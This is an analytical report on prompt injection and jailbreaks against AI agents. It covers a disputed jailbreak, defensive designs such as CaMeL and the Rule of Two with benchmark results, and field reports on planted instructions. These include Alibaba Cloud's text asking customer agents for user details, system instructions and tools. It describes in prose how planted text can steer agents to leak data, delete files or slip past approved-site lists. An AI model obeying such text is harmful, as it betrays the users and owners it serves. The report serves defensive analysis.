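Most contests set no limit on failed attempts, but a company running a commercial service can watch for suspicious requests, block them and close the accounts that sent them.

The clearest case is a jailbreak, where the attacker is the user. According to HEAL Security, Anthropic said that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours on Claude Fable 5 before its release in June 2026 without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that opens up many kinds of forbidden request. Within days of the release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced a way around the safeguards. The headline of Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) presented the announcement as fact.

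Anthropic disputed it, according to SecurityWeek. The company said that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also said it had reviewed recent use of the model and found nobody who had obtained truly dangerous material from it. The two accounts are partly about different things, since someone can get a model to break a rule without getting anything useful. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and it is also the source of the 1,000-hour figure.

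Fable 5's protection came largely from filters around the model, which also catch harmless requests. The day after the launch, a writer for Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" and the filter passed the question to a weaker model, according to *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. The same article reports that Anthropic's newer filters catch harmful requests more reliably and are much cheaper to run. With Fable 5.2, released in November, the company recorded about 55 percent fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 and said the safeguards were just as robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If that is right, defenders can check more requests without driving customers away.

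Cheap filters also let a company respond quickly to a new attack. It can train a filter on the first few examples, often long before it could retrain the model. This could work well against attackers who reuse one idea. The 63 attacks that came from a single template in the 2026 contest were nearly identical in wording, so a filter trained on three or four of them might have stopped most of the others. A filter would probably do less against a new idea. Nasr and colleagues' program got past three of the four filters it faced more than 90 percent of the time, with attacks that often looked like ordinary office instructions. Nasr and colleagues still recommend such filters as one useful layer of defense, because many attackers are unsophisticated.

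Bans change the arithmetic as well. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that after each failure the company notices and closes the account with probability *q*. The attacker's chance of succeeding before losing the account is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

With *p* at 1 percent and no bans, a patient attacker eventually succeeds. If the company catches 1 percent of failed attempts and bans the attacker when it does, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls to about 50 percent. Catching 5 percent of failures lowers it to 17 percent, and catching 20 percent lowers it to 5 percent. Even fairly poor detection therefore greatly reduces the attacker's chance of success, as long as a ban really stops the attacker.

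Banning accounts often won't stop an attacker. With a 17 percent chance of success per account, an attacker needs about six accounts on average, which is easy if anyone can open one with a new email address but much harder if each requires a verified identity and a payment card. Bans help more when the company also uses each one to improve its filter, because the attacker's next account then has a lower chance of success.

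Indirect prompt injection largely avoids these defences, because sending an email or publishing a web page doesn't require an account that the AI company could close. The attacker can open an account to practise on with harmless test data, keep the attempts few enough to look like ordinary use, and then send victims only the finished text. That text may not work every time. When Dziemian and colleagues retried the contest's successful attacks on the same models, many failed. But at least half worked again on Claude and GPT models, and an attacker with a text that reliable needs to target only two or three victims rather than make a hundred attempts on one.

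## Designs that limit what a manipulated agent can do

Owners who expect some planted text to manipulate their agents can still limit what those agents can do afterwards. If most owners did this, attackers would gain little from manipulation, however often it worked. Since 2025, researchers have shown that such limits can be very effective. But the limits also stop agents from doing some of the work people want, so it is uncertain how many owners will accept them.

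### CaMeL: a plan that planted text cannot rewrite

The best-known design is CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Willison explains it with an example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

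An ordinary agent would read the notes and then decide what to do next, so text planted in the notes could change its decision. CaMeL settles the steps before any model reads the notes:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
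3. When the program needs something from the notes, the interpreter gives them to a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools. The program fixes the form of the answer, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the answer under a name. The planning model never sees it.
5. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. It also tracks which values came from which others, so an address taken from the notes remains marked as coming from them.
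6. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tags and allows or denies the call.

An attacker might edit the notes to instruct the assistant to forward the user's whole mailbox. This may fool the quarantined model, but that model cannot send anything, and the program contains no step that forwards a mailbox.

A cleverer attacker would replace Bob's address with their own. The program would then run as planned and send the document to the wrong person. Willison's earlier design, which also used two models but had no tags, could not stop this. In CaMeL, the tag shows that the address came from the notes, so a policy can require the recipient to be someone the user already trusts. If the address is unknown, the assistant can ask the user.

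The attacker could also keep Bob's address and replace the document's name with that of a salary file. A policy that checked only the recipient would miss this. A policy that also checked who may read the file would stop it, unless Bob was allowed to read the salary file, in which case he would receive the wrong document. The protection therefore depends on someone having written the right policies.

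### Fewer attacks and fewer finished tasks

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, the simulation mentioned earlier, which has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, team chat and travel. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, divided these tasks among small teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
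|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL made a large difference to two of the older models, but the newest ones already resisted almost all the attacks without it. It could still be useful for the newest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score may reflect weak attacks in the benchmark rather than a strong model, since every leading model has failed against people who adapt their attacks.

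They ran CaMeL without any policies, so these results come from the fixed plan alone. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, show what the policies add. They ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with policies off and then on:

| Model and setting | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, policies off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
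| GPT-5.2, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The policies blocked the last five attacks but almost halved the work the agent completed. The benchmark probably understates how useful they are, because in about two-thirds of its pairings of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool that the plan would never use, so the fixed plan is enough. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would probably target the values passed to the tools in the plan instead, for example by changing an account number, and only the policies protect those values.

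Estimates vary on how much these protections reduce an agent's ability to complete tasks. According to Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, the original design completed 67 percent of AgentDojo's tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the study's own rival design completed 59 and let few attacks through. The study's designers had a reason to prefer their own system, but Garby and colleagues' results also suggest that the policies keep agents from completing many tasks.

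CaMeL also takes more computing than an undefended agent. For the median task, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.8 times as much text going into the models and 2.7 times as much coming out. Tallam and Miller add that a large company may have hundreds of tools, each needing a policy that someone must write and update.

Some of these drawbacks are shrinking. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, CaMeL without policies reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models Peters-Gill and colleagues tested. The reduction was only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, which are better at writing a complete plan in advance. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose plan can explicitly approve a particular piece of untrusted data before anyone has read it. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policies, and only two of 1,296 attacks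 on it succeeded.

### What a fixed plan does not prevent

In both of those successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment. CaMeL's designers deliberately don't try to stop this kind of attack. Like the fraudulent invoice described earlier, the altered file doesn't need to override any instruction.

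CaMeL also does not check what the assistant tells its user. Tallam and Miller point out that a summary can repeat a planted instruction, which the user may then carry out. Garby and colleagues found that secrets could leak through parts of the program that CaMeL's tracking did not cover.

The protection can disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues had a team of three agents summarise information about job applicants and send it to a colleague. Each agent ran CaMeL, but the first put database text in its message to another agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. An instruction planted in the database therefore became part of the second agent's plan, and that agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Sending instructions and data separately stopped all such attacks in the tests, but lowered the agents' success rate on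 the industrial tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before choosing each action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote out in advance what to do in every situation it could foresee. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks, and the agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add a step to the plan, but could steer the agent into an existing one. For example, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could make the agent click through to a malicious site. Policies do little to prevent this, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the cursor.

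Command lines pose a similar problem. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified check based on CaMeL on agents that run shell commands, and attacks succeeded about as often as without it. The result applies only to that simplified version. Still, CaMeL currently suits coding and browser agents least, and the most damaging demonstrations described earlier involved those agents.

### Removing one ingredient

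Owners can also limit the harm without adopting a new architecture, by removing part of the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that removing any one of the three stops data theft, however easily the model can be manipulated. The attacker needs private data to steal, untrusted text to get instructions to the model, and a way to send the data out.

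Willison thinks an agent's ability to send data out is usually the easiest capability to remove. Vendors did this in most of the cases he lists, without making the model itself harder to manipulate. He is scornful of filters that catch 95 percent of attacks, because an attacker will look for the other 5 percent. He also points out that users now connect tools from different suppliers to one agent. Each tool may be safe by itself, but the combination may not be, and no supplier is responsible for it.

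The trifecta covers only theft. An agent that deletes files or pays a fraudster does harm without sending any secrets out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third ingredient to include changing anything as well as communicating. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- it processes untrusted input;
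- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta gives three examples of how a designer might comply:

| Agent | What it may do freely | What the designer restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Read the web and use the customer's private details | A person confirms each booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses from trusted sources |
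| Research assistant | Read the web, fill in forms and contact any site | The browser has no logged-in accounts and little private data |
| Internal coding agent | Use and change a company's live systems | Filters remove material from untrusted authors |

The rule can be hard to apply. A designer might have counted only two properties for Cline's issue agent, because its own machine held little worth stealing. But the agent shared a cache with the publishing job, which in effect gave it the third. The coding example is also hard to put into practice, since programmers constantly use code from people they don't know.

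Meta accepts that an agent can follow the rule and still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it. It also concedes that some popular uses fit the rule badly, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions.

### The British warning

David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection may never be fixed the way SQL injection was. If he is right, owners should limit agents' authority permanently, even as models improve. He recommends controls that do not depend on a model's judgement, and cites CaMeL as one of the first major publications on such designs. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he wrote, a language model may be the wrong tool for the job.

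He also passes on a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an agent reading a stranger's email could do only what the stranger could do. This would have stopped most of the attacks on office assistants, but an assistant would also need further checks before it could update a customer's record after reading that customer's email.

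The history of SQL injection makes David C pessimistic that owners will protect their systems. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases but few had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches to produce better default settings. He fears a similar wave as organisations build language models into most of their software. The comparison may be too optimistic, because website owners could eventually install a complete fix without losing any features, while CaMeL's policies and Meta's rule both take something away from the user.

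### Strict settings for a few users

Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, is one of the clearest examples of a major product removing part of the trifecta. It limits the ways that data can leave. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT can then browse only stored copies of web pages, cannot download files for analysis and may not show images in its answers. Deep research and agent mode stop working. Planted text can still make an answer wrong, and the setting has no effect on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

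OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says Lockdown Mode is for higher-risk users. OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it was "not meant for everyone" (quoted in Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*). Willison welcomed it because its restrictions don't rely on a model's judgement, but he inferred that ChatGPT's normal settings don't reliably stop a determined data thief. Users can also switch the protection off for a single chat, and might do so to use a feature it blocks.

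Other companies apply narrower limits to all users, and researchers have repeatedly found gaps in them. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, could contact only approved websites, but the list included Anthropic's own service, where an attacker could open an account to receive stolen files. The approved list for Google's Antigravity, a coding product, included a site that lets anyone record incoming requests. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, and when the user opened those emails, images in them could carry data out.

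In July 2026 Willison described a similar gap in the ordinary Claude chatbot. Claude could open only web addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, plus links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul used those links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following them. This fix works however an attacker words the planted text, so it is likely to last longer than training against one attack. But in each of these products, one badly chosen exception was enough to let data out despite the restrictions.

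Most companies build or buy their own agents, which may have fewer limits. Writing for the security firm Sophos, McKerchar says in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that agents in businesses often combine all three ingredients. Sophos sells security products and so has an interest in stressing the risk, but the surveys described earlier also suggest that many businesses gave agents authority before they had suitable safeguards.

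### Approval without reading

CaMeL, the Rule of Two and most commercial agents all rely on a person to approve the riskiest actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of its permission requests. This does not prove that they approve without reading, since most requests are probably harmless. But they reject 39 percent of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval. They seem to pay attention to a few decisions that matter to them and click through the rest. This fits the earlier experiment, in which testers let most dangerous commands through.

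By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking for approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Approval is therefore more likely to work if the agent asks rarely. Users are more likely to consider a request carefully if the agent asks only when it is about to send a file to an unknown address than if it asks fifty times a day.

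In October Anthropic announced that it would extend "auto mode", the automatic check that replaced most of these requests in Claude Code, to most of its apps. The check is a trained classifier, so it makes harmful actions less likely but does not rule them out the way withholding a tool does. In tests by the firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded without it, so the tests provide little evidence of the check's effect. The attacks were also written for an older model, so they were not adapted to auto mode.

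Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but doubts that it could stop an agent from installing a malicious package when a project's instructions present the installation as a normal step. Anthropic still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Restraint against competition

Safe designs restrict the versatility that makes agents attractive. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) quotes a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, whose designs deliberately prevent agents "from solving arbitrary tasks". AI companies, however, compete to sell agents that can do almost anything. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25 percent more proposed code changes. The most productive programmers may have been the first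 to switch it on, but a manager who sees that figure will be reluctant to bring back the interruptions that auto mode removes.

A sensible owner might refuse the safer design because it can cost more than the attacks it prevents. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a month, each completed task saves $5, and CaMeL's policies cause it to complete 300 fewer, roughly the loss that Garby and colleagues measured. The policies then cost $1,500 a month. If a successful attack would cost the owner $100,000, the policies are worth using only if they lower the monthly chance of such an attack by at least 1.5 percentage points. An owner who has never heard of a comparable theft will probably think the chance is much lower than that to begin with. If better models and designs reduced the loss to 50 tasks, the policies would only need to lower the chance by 0.25 percentage points.

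The owner in this example counts only their own losses, but the false Cline release went to people who had no say in how Cline set up its agent. When most of the harm falls on customers or strangers, even a well-informed owner may choose too little protection.

In late 2026, competition had more influence than caution on the design of general-purpose agents. OpenAI reserved its strictest setting for a minority of users and did not extend it to its coding agent, while Anthropic made longer unsupervised work the default. Both companies also added protections, and Anthropic's auto mode may well be safer than the habits it replaced. But these measures mostly make attacks less likely to succeed, without reducing the authority a successful attacker gains. Designers are more likely to restrict agents' authority in narrow jobs such as paying invoices, where they can list the necessary steps in advance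 and a bank or regulator may insist on limits.

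## What attackers have done outside the laboratory

In the Cline incident, someone manipulated an AI system to get into a company's software. Most of the other attacks described so far were demonstrations by researchers, who chose manipulation because they study it. Criminals can commit easier crimes, so they will probably manipulate AI systems only when it pays better or gets them past an obstacle.

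### Google's search of the web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for planted instructions on public web pages. The search used Common Crawl, an archive that copies two to three billion pages a month from the English-speaking web. Software first picked out pages with phrases typical of prompt injection, such as text addressed to any AI that reads the page. Google's Gemini model then classified the text by its purpose and by whether it looked out of place, and people checked the results. These extra steps were needed because most of the first matches were articles that quoted such phrases to explain prompt injection.

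The genuine finds had a wide range of purposes:

| Kind | What the text tried to do |
|---|---|
| Prank | Make an assistant change its tone |
| Guidance | Get AI summaries of the page to include useful context |
| Promotion | Get assistants to recommend one business over others |
| Deterrence | Keep AI systems off the site, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading |
| Data theft | Make an agent send out private information |
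| Destruction | Make an agent delete the files on its user's computer |

Google classed only the texts aimed at data theft or destruction as malicious. It found few attempts at data theft, and these were much cruder than the promotional texts. At least one of the promotional texts seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. The destructive texts could do great damage if an agent obeyed them, but Google thought that unlikely. Most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

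Google also found no significant use of the data-stealing attacks that security researchers had published in 2025. Copying one takes little skill, as the attacker who targeted Cline showed by reusing a researcher's wording. The lack of significant use suggests that few criminals were interested in attacking agents this way.

Google repeated the search on several monthly archives and found 32 percent more malicious texts in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace the number would triple in a year. But Google gave no totals, so the increase could be from 50 texts to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. If the numbers are small, one person posting the same joke on a few sites could account for much of the increase. The count also doesn't show how many agents obeyed the texts.

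Google probably missed the best attacks because it searched for well-known phrases, and the attacks that beat filters in Nasr and colleagues' tests often read like ordinary office instructions. The archive also leaves out most social media and all private email and calendars, which attackers used in several of the most successful demonstrations. Google's results are good evidence that the open web was not full of competent attacks in early 2026, but they provide little evidence about attacks aimed at a particular company.

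### Scam adverts and tools for sale

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, is more alarming. It describes attackers as actively using planted text, and lists 22 techniques found on live websites. In the best example, a page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments contained 24 hidden attempts to make an automated advert checker approve it. The code labelled the different methods, perhaps because the page's author was testing which ones worked. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such text fooled an advert checker in actual use.

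The other finds included a page impersonating a betting site to get AI recommendations and a script that tried to make agents buy a subscription. Unit 42 graded each text by its author's intent, so a one-line request to delete a database counts as "critical" even if hardly any agent would obey it. Unit 42 and Google may have found much the same material and disagreed mainly about how to describe it. The security firm Forcepoint published a third field report in the same week as Google's, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* cited the Google and Forcepoint reports as evidence that "traps" for agents were slowly filling the web.

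The scam advert suggests one case where criminals do have a reason to choose manipulation. The seller of the glasses wanted to cheat people and had no use for an agent's authority. But if an AI system decides which adverts people see, a scammer has to get past it first. As more companies use AI to screen adverts, emails and job applications, more ordinary fraudsters will have this problem.

Criminals can also buy ready-made tools. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, from July 2026, describes tools sold on closed criminal forums by subscription, from about $150 a month. The tools hid instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, and some sellers planned to use online adverts as well. One invitation contained an instruction for the victim's assistant to upload financial data and then delete the instruction. The invitation appeared in the calendar before the victim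 accepted it. Nassi and colleagues had reached Gemini the same way a year earlier.

Attackers can afford such a subscription, since the $5,000 that a one-day hole earned the attacker in the illustrative calculation would pay for almost three years of it. It is less clear whether the tools work. Proofpoint doubted that an agent would even process the text in one of the PDFs, because of where the program had put it.

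Press headlines about these findings in August, such as Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), went further than the evidence. An advertisement shows that somebody hopes to sell a tool, but Proofpoint reported no buyers or victims, and had not seen criminals use hidden text in this way regularly or on a large scale. It suspected that criminals had little reason to change their methods while tricking people still worked so well, but expected more of them to switch as companies adopted more AI applications worth attacking.

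Planted text can influence strangers' agents. In October 2026, researchers were tracking a group of agents that kept querying Alibaba's map service. They hid a description of a messaging service on a website, claiming the service could help with such queries, and agents soon began writing to it, according to TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* (2026). The offer worked because it seemed useful for the agents' task. One agent explained its task but refused to give further details of its system, citing security. Tencent said the agents were part of a test of outside models.

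### Alibaba Cloud's questions to visiting agents

In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud, a large, legitimate company, admitted sending instructions to its customers' AI agents. A developer had been using its official command-line tool for about an hour when some requests began to fail. Instead of the usual responses, the company's servers returned 7,153 bytes of text written for an AI agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the text included requests for the user's login name, the email address attached to their code, their public internet address and the location of their project, as well as the agent's model, task, instructions and list of tools.

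The developer's cloud queries did not require any of this. The last few items would also be very useful to anyone planning to manipulate the agent later, because they show what it can do and what its owner has told it not to do.

The developer then checked whether someone had tampered with the tool or the connection. A separate program got the same response, with a valid Alibaba certificate. According to ITHome's *Phishing prompt injection from an official command-line tool?* (2026, in Chinese), the text appeared whenever a request carried the official tool's exact identifying string, and changing the version number in that string restored normal answers. These tests suggested that the text came from Alibaba's servers, though another forum user could not reproduce the result.

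Alibaba Cloud confirmed on 2 December that the text was its own. It said that frequent calls by an AI agent had triggered a defence against abuse, and that it wanted the information only to tell malicious automated traffic from ordinary use. It promised to use such countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts. Its account does not explain why a single request could bring back the text. The Hacker News suggests that the earlier hour of heavy use may have affected the developer's set-up. The company has not said whether any agent sent it the information.

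Alibaba may have been truthful about its purpose, but it could have blocked the requests and asked the account holder to explain them. Instead, it asked the agent, and an obedient agent might have disclosed a confidential project without its owner knowing. The text also came through a tool that the customer had good reason to trust, unlike text on a random web page.

Other businesses have done similar things, including the 31 companies that Microsoft caught trying to plant favourable memories in AI assistants. A respectable company cannot break into its customers' computers, so manipulating their AI agents may be its only covert way to influence them. Criminals have many other methods, and this difference may explain why businesses feature so prominently in the evidence from real attacks.

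### Two forecasts that attackers would keep things simple

In May 2020 the security specialist Bruce Schneier forecast in the magazine *IEEE Computer* that attackers would probably get into most machine-learning systems through insecure software. His essay, which he reposted as *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023), compared research on attacking these systems with research on breaking ciphers in the 1990s. Complex mathematical attacks made good academic papers in both fields, but Schneier expected attackers to target the ordinary computers and networks that models run on.

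A gradient shows how each small change to an input would shift a model's answer. Researchers use gradients to find the tiny alterations that make a classifier mistake a building for a dinosaur. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

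*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) explains why gradients are of little use to attackers against systems that monitor a network for intruders. An outsider cannot see the model's parameters and usually cannot send it trial inputs. The features used by the model also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change them independently. Simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical.

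Attackers can still manage without calculating gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to attack a malware detector, but noted that a criminal could instead make random changes to a file and keep whichever worked best. Prompt injection is even simpler, because anyone who can write an email can write a planted instruction. The finding about gradients is therefore a good reason to doubt that criminals will use finely calculated images, but not to doubt that they will use planted text. Schneier's forecast is a more serious challenge to the argument, because it implies that attackers will usually not target the model at all.

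### How criminals breached LiteLLM

The breach of LiteLLM in March 2026 is a good test of that forecast. LiteLLM lets a company's software reach many different AI models through one gateway, so the computers that run it often hold valuable keys to AI and cloud services. The criminal group TeamPCP got malicious code into it as follows, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* and to LiteLLM's chief executive and technical chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*:

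1. The attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, a free tool that scans software for security flaws.
2. LiteLLM's build system downloaded it automatically, because nobody had fixed which version of Trivy to use.
3. The scanner ran in an environment that held LiteLLM's long-lived publishing credentials, and stole them.
4. On 24 March the attackers used the credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages.

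The malicious versions collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets from the computers of people who installed them. One ran every time Python started, even if the user never opened LiteLLM. Datadog (2026) traced the breach to a wider campaign that began with Trivy on 19 March and reached another Python package, telnyx, on 27 March.

Two reports of the break-in differ but probably refer to the same theft. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) said that someone might have compromised a maintainer's PyPI account, and Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* describes hijacked accounts. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the attackers got the maintainer's credentials through Trivy, which fits both.

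The sources also disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes and Snyk about three hours. Snyk puts LiteLLM downloads at 3.4 million a day. At that rate, there would be roughly 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes and 425,000 in three hours, though many would have been of older, safe versions.

None of these accounts involves a manipulated model. In ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, Cory Michal, head of security at the software firm AppOmni, said the breach was more serious than earlier incidents with AI tools because it went beyond prompt injection or abuse of a model's behaviour. The security firm Hudson Rock later linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). This doesn't mean the thieves got deep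 into every company, but no known case of manipulation comes close to this scale.

Attackers breached LiteLLM again on 21 October, using an exposed master key. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) reports that somebody had put the key in a public code repository in May, and that the team marked it for cancellation but never cancelled it. The company first suspected a recently patched flaw, then traced the breach to the key in its full analysis two days later.

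The key gave access to an experimental platform for AI agents. LiteLLM had given the platform a token belonging to the owner of its whole GitHub organisation, so that the platform could propose code changes. The attacker took this token, used it to steal two engineers' tokens, started a malicious release as one engineer and approved it as the other. People downloaded the release about 49,000 times in under two hours. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could run at the victims' expense.

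Schneier's forecast fits both breaches well. The October attacker gained power that LiteLLM had granted to an AI platform, as we would expect from the argument's first premise, but used a leaked key to do it. Even LiteLLM's *17 posts tagged with "security"* (2026) read much like any other software company's records. They include an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks users' keys.

Still, these are two attacks on one company. At Cline, manipulation came first and the stolen token afterwards. A planted instruction would also have been a poor way to break into LiteLLM in March if no agent there was reading strangers' messages. Ordinary theft is likely to remain the usual method while companies leave keys exposed.

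### The spam precedent

Spam filtering provides the longest record of constant attacks on machine-learning systems. Filters learn from messages that users mark as unwanted. Spammers responded by misspelling suspicious words, adding paragraphs of innocent text and putting their message inside a picture. Filters learned to catch each of these tricks, because a spammer must send many similar messages to make money and every copy gives the filter another example to learn from. Spammers then moved on to new tricks. After more than twenty years, most people see little of the spam sent to them, but spammers are still sending it.

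Spam survives because sending another message costs almost nothing. Suppose that a million messages cost $50 to send and each sale earns the spammer $30. If a filter stops 99.9 percent of them, 1,000 still arrive, and two sales are enough to make a profit. The email company could block more, but its customers would lose more genuine mail, so both accept a small amount of spam.

No single spam message works for long, yet spamming has lasted for decades. This weakens the objection that attacks on AI systems cannot last. Google seems to expect something similar with prompt injection. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) wrote that it was not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on."

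Spam shows that a permanent contest between attackers and defenders can do limited harm. A message that gets past the filter usually takes the recipient a second or two to delete, and the spammer earns nothing unless a person falls for it. An AI agent might act on the message at once. Suppose ten malicious messages a month get past a company's filter. They do little harm if they reach only people who delete them, but if one in ten makes an agent pay a false invoice for $5,000, the company loses $60,000 a year.

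Attempts to get assistants to recommend a business are the most like spam, since they are cheap, numerous and individually almost harmless. Companies will probably come to tolerate them. Filters are less useful against targeted theft, because an attacker who sends one carefully written message to one company gives them no repeated examples to learn from. Owners would have to rely more on limiting what their agents are allowed to do.

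### Attacks that nobody reports

There are probably more cases than the publicly known ones. Logs may record a manipulated agent's actions under its owner's name. One developer found Alibaba Cloud's prompts while looking into a series of failed requests, but another customer's agent might have answered the questions in them without telling the customer. A victim who discovers a theft may not know that planted text caused it, or may prefer not to disclose it.

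Conventional attacks go unnoticed too. Trend Micro reports that people discovered the March malware in LiteLLM because a bug in it crashed their computers. Better-written malware might have gone on stealing for much longer. Help Net Security reports that in October the attacker deleted some of the records investigators would have used. So under-reporting does not by itself show that manipulation is catching up with hacking, although manipulation may be harder to recognise.

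The evidence can also be biased toward overstating the threat, because a security firm's count of planted texts can make a few pranks look like widespread crime.

Thieves were probably not manipulating agents on a large scale unnoticed by mid-2026, because a large criminal trade is difficult to hide completely. Victims notice missing money, and stolen data tends to turn up, as the LiteLLM archive did. Proofpoint was also watching the forums where criminals discuss their methods, and the sellers there were still developing and testing their tools in mid-2026.

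The same reasoning is much weaker for governments. The best-known attempt linked to a state is the Pravda network, and researchers disagree about its effect on chatbots. Neither Google nor Proofpoint attributes any of its findings to a government. Intelligence agencies have skilled hackers, so they may not need to manipulate AI systems. But an agency that had secretly read a ministry's email through its AI assistant would not advertise the method on a forum or sell the data, and the ministry would have no missing money to prompt an investigation.

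## How the record compares with conventional hacking

The known losses from manipulating AI systems are small, but ordinary cybercrime is needed as a yardstick to say how small. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the latest official count for the United States. People and organisations reported losing $20.877 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26 percent more than the year before, and most of them had been deceived rather than hacked:

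| Kind of crime | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion |
| False technical or customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion |
| All fraud | 452,868 | $17.70 billion |
| Personal data breaches | 67,456 | $1.31 billion |
| Data breaches at organisations, ransomware, malware, botnets and SIM swaps | 10,153 | $518 million |
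| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.88 billion |

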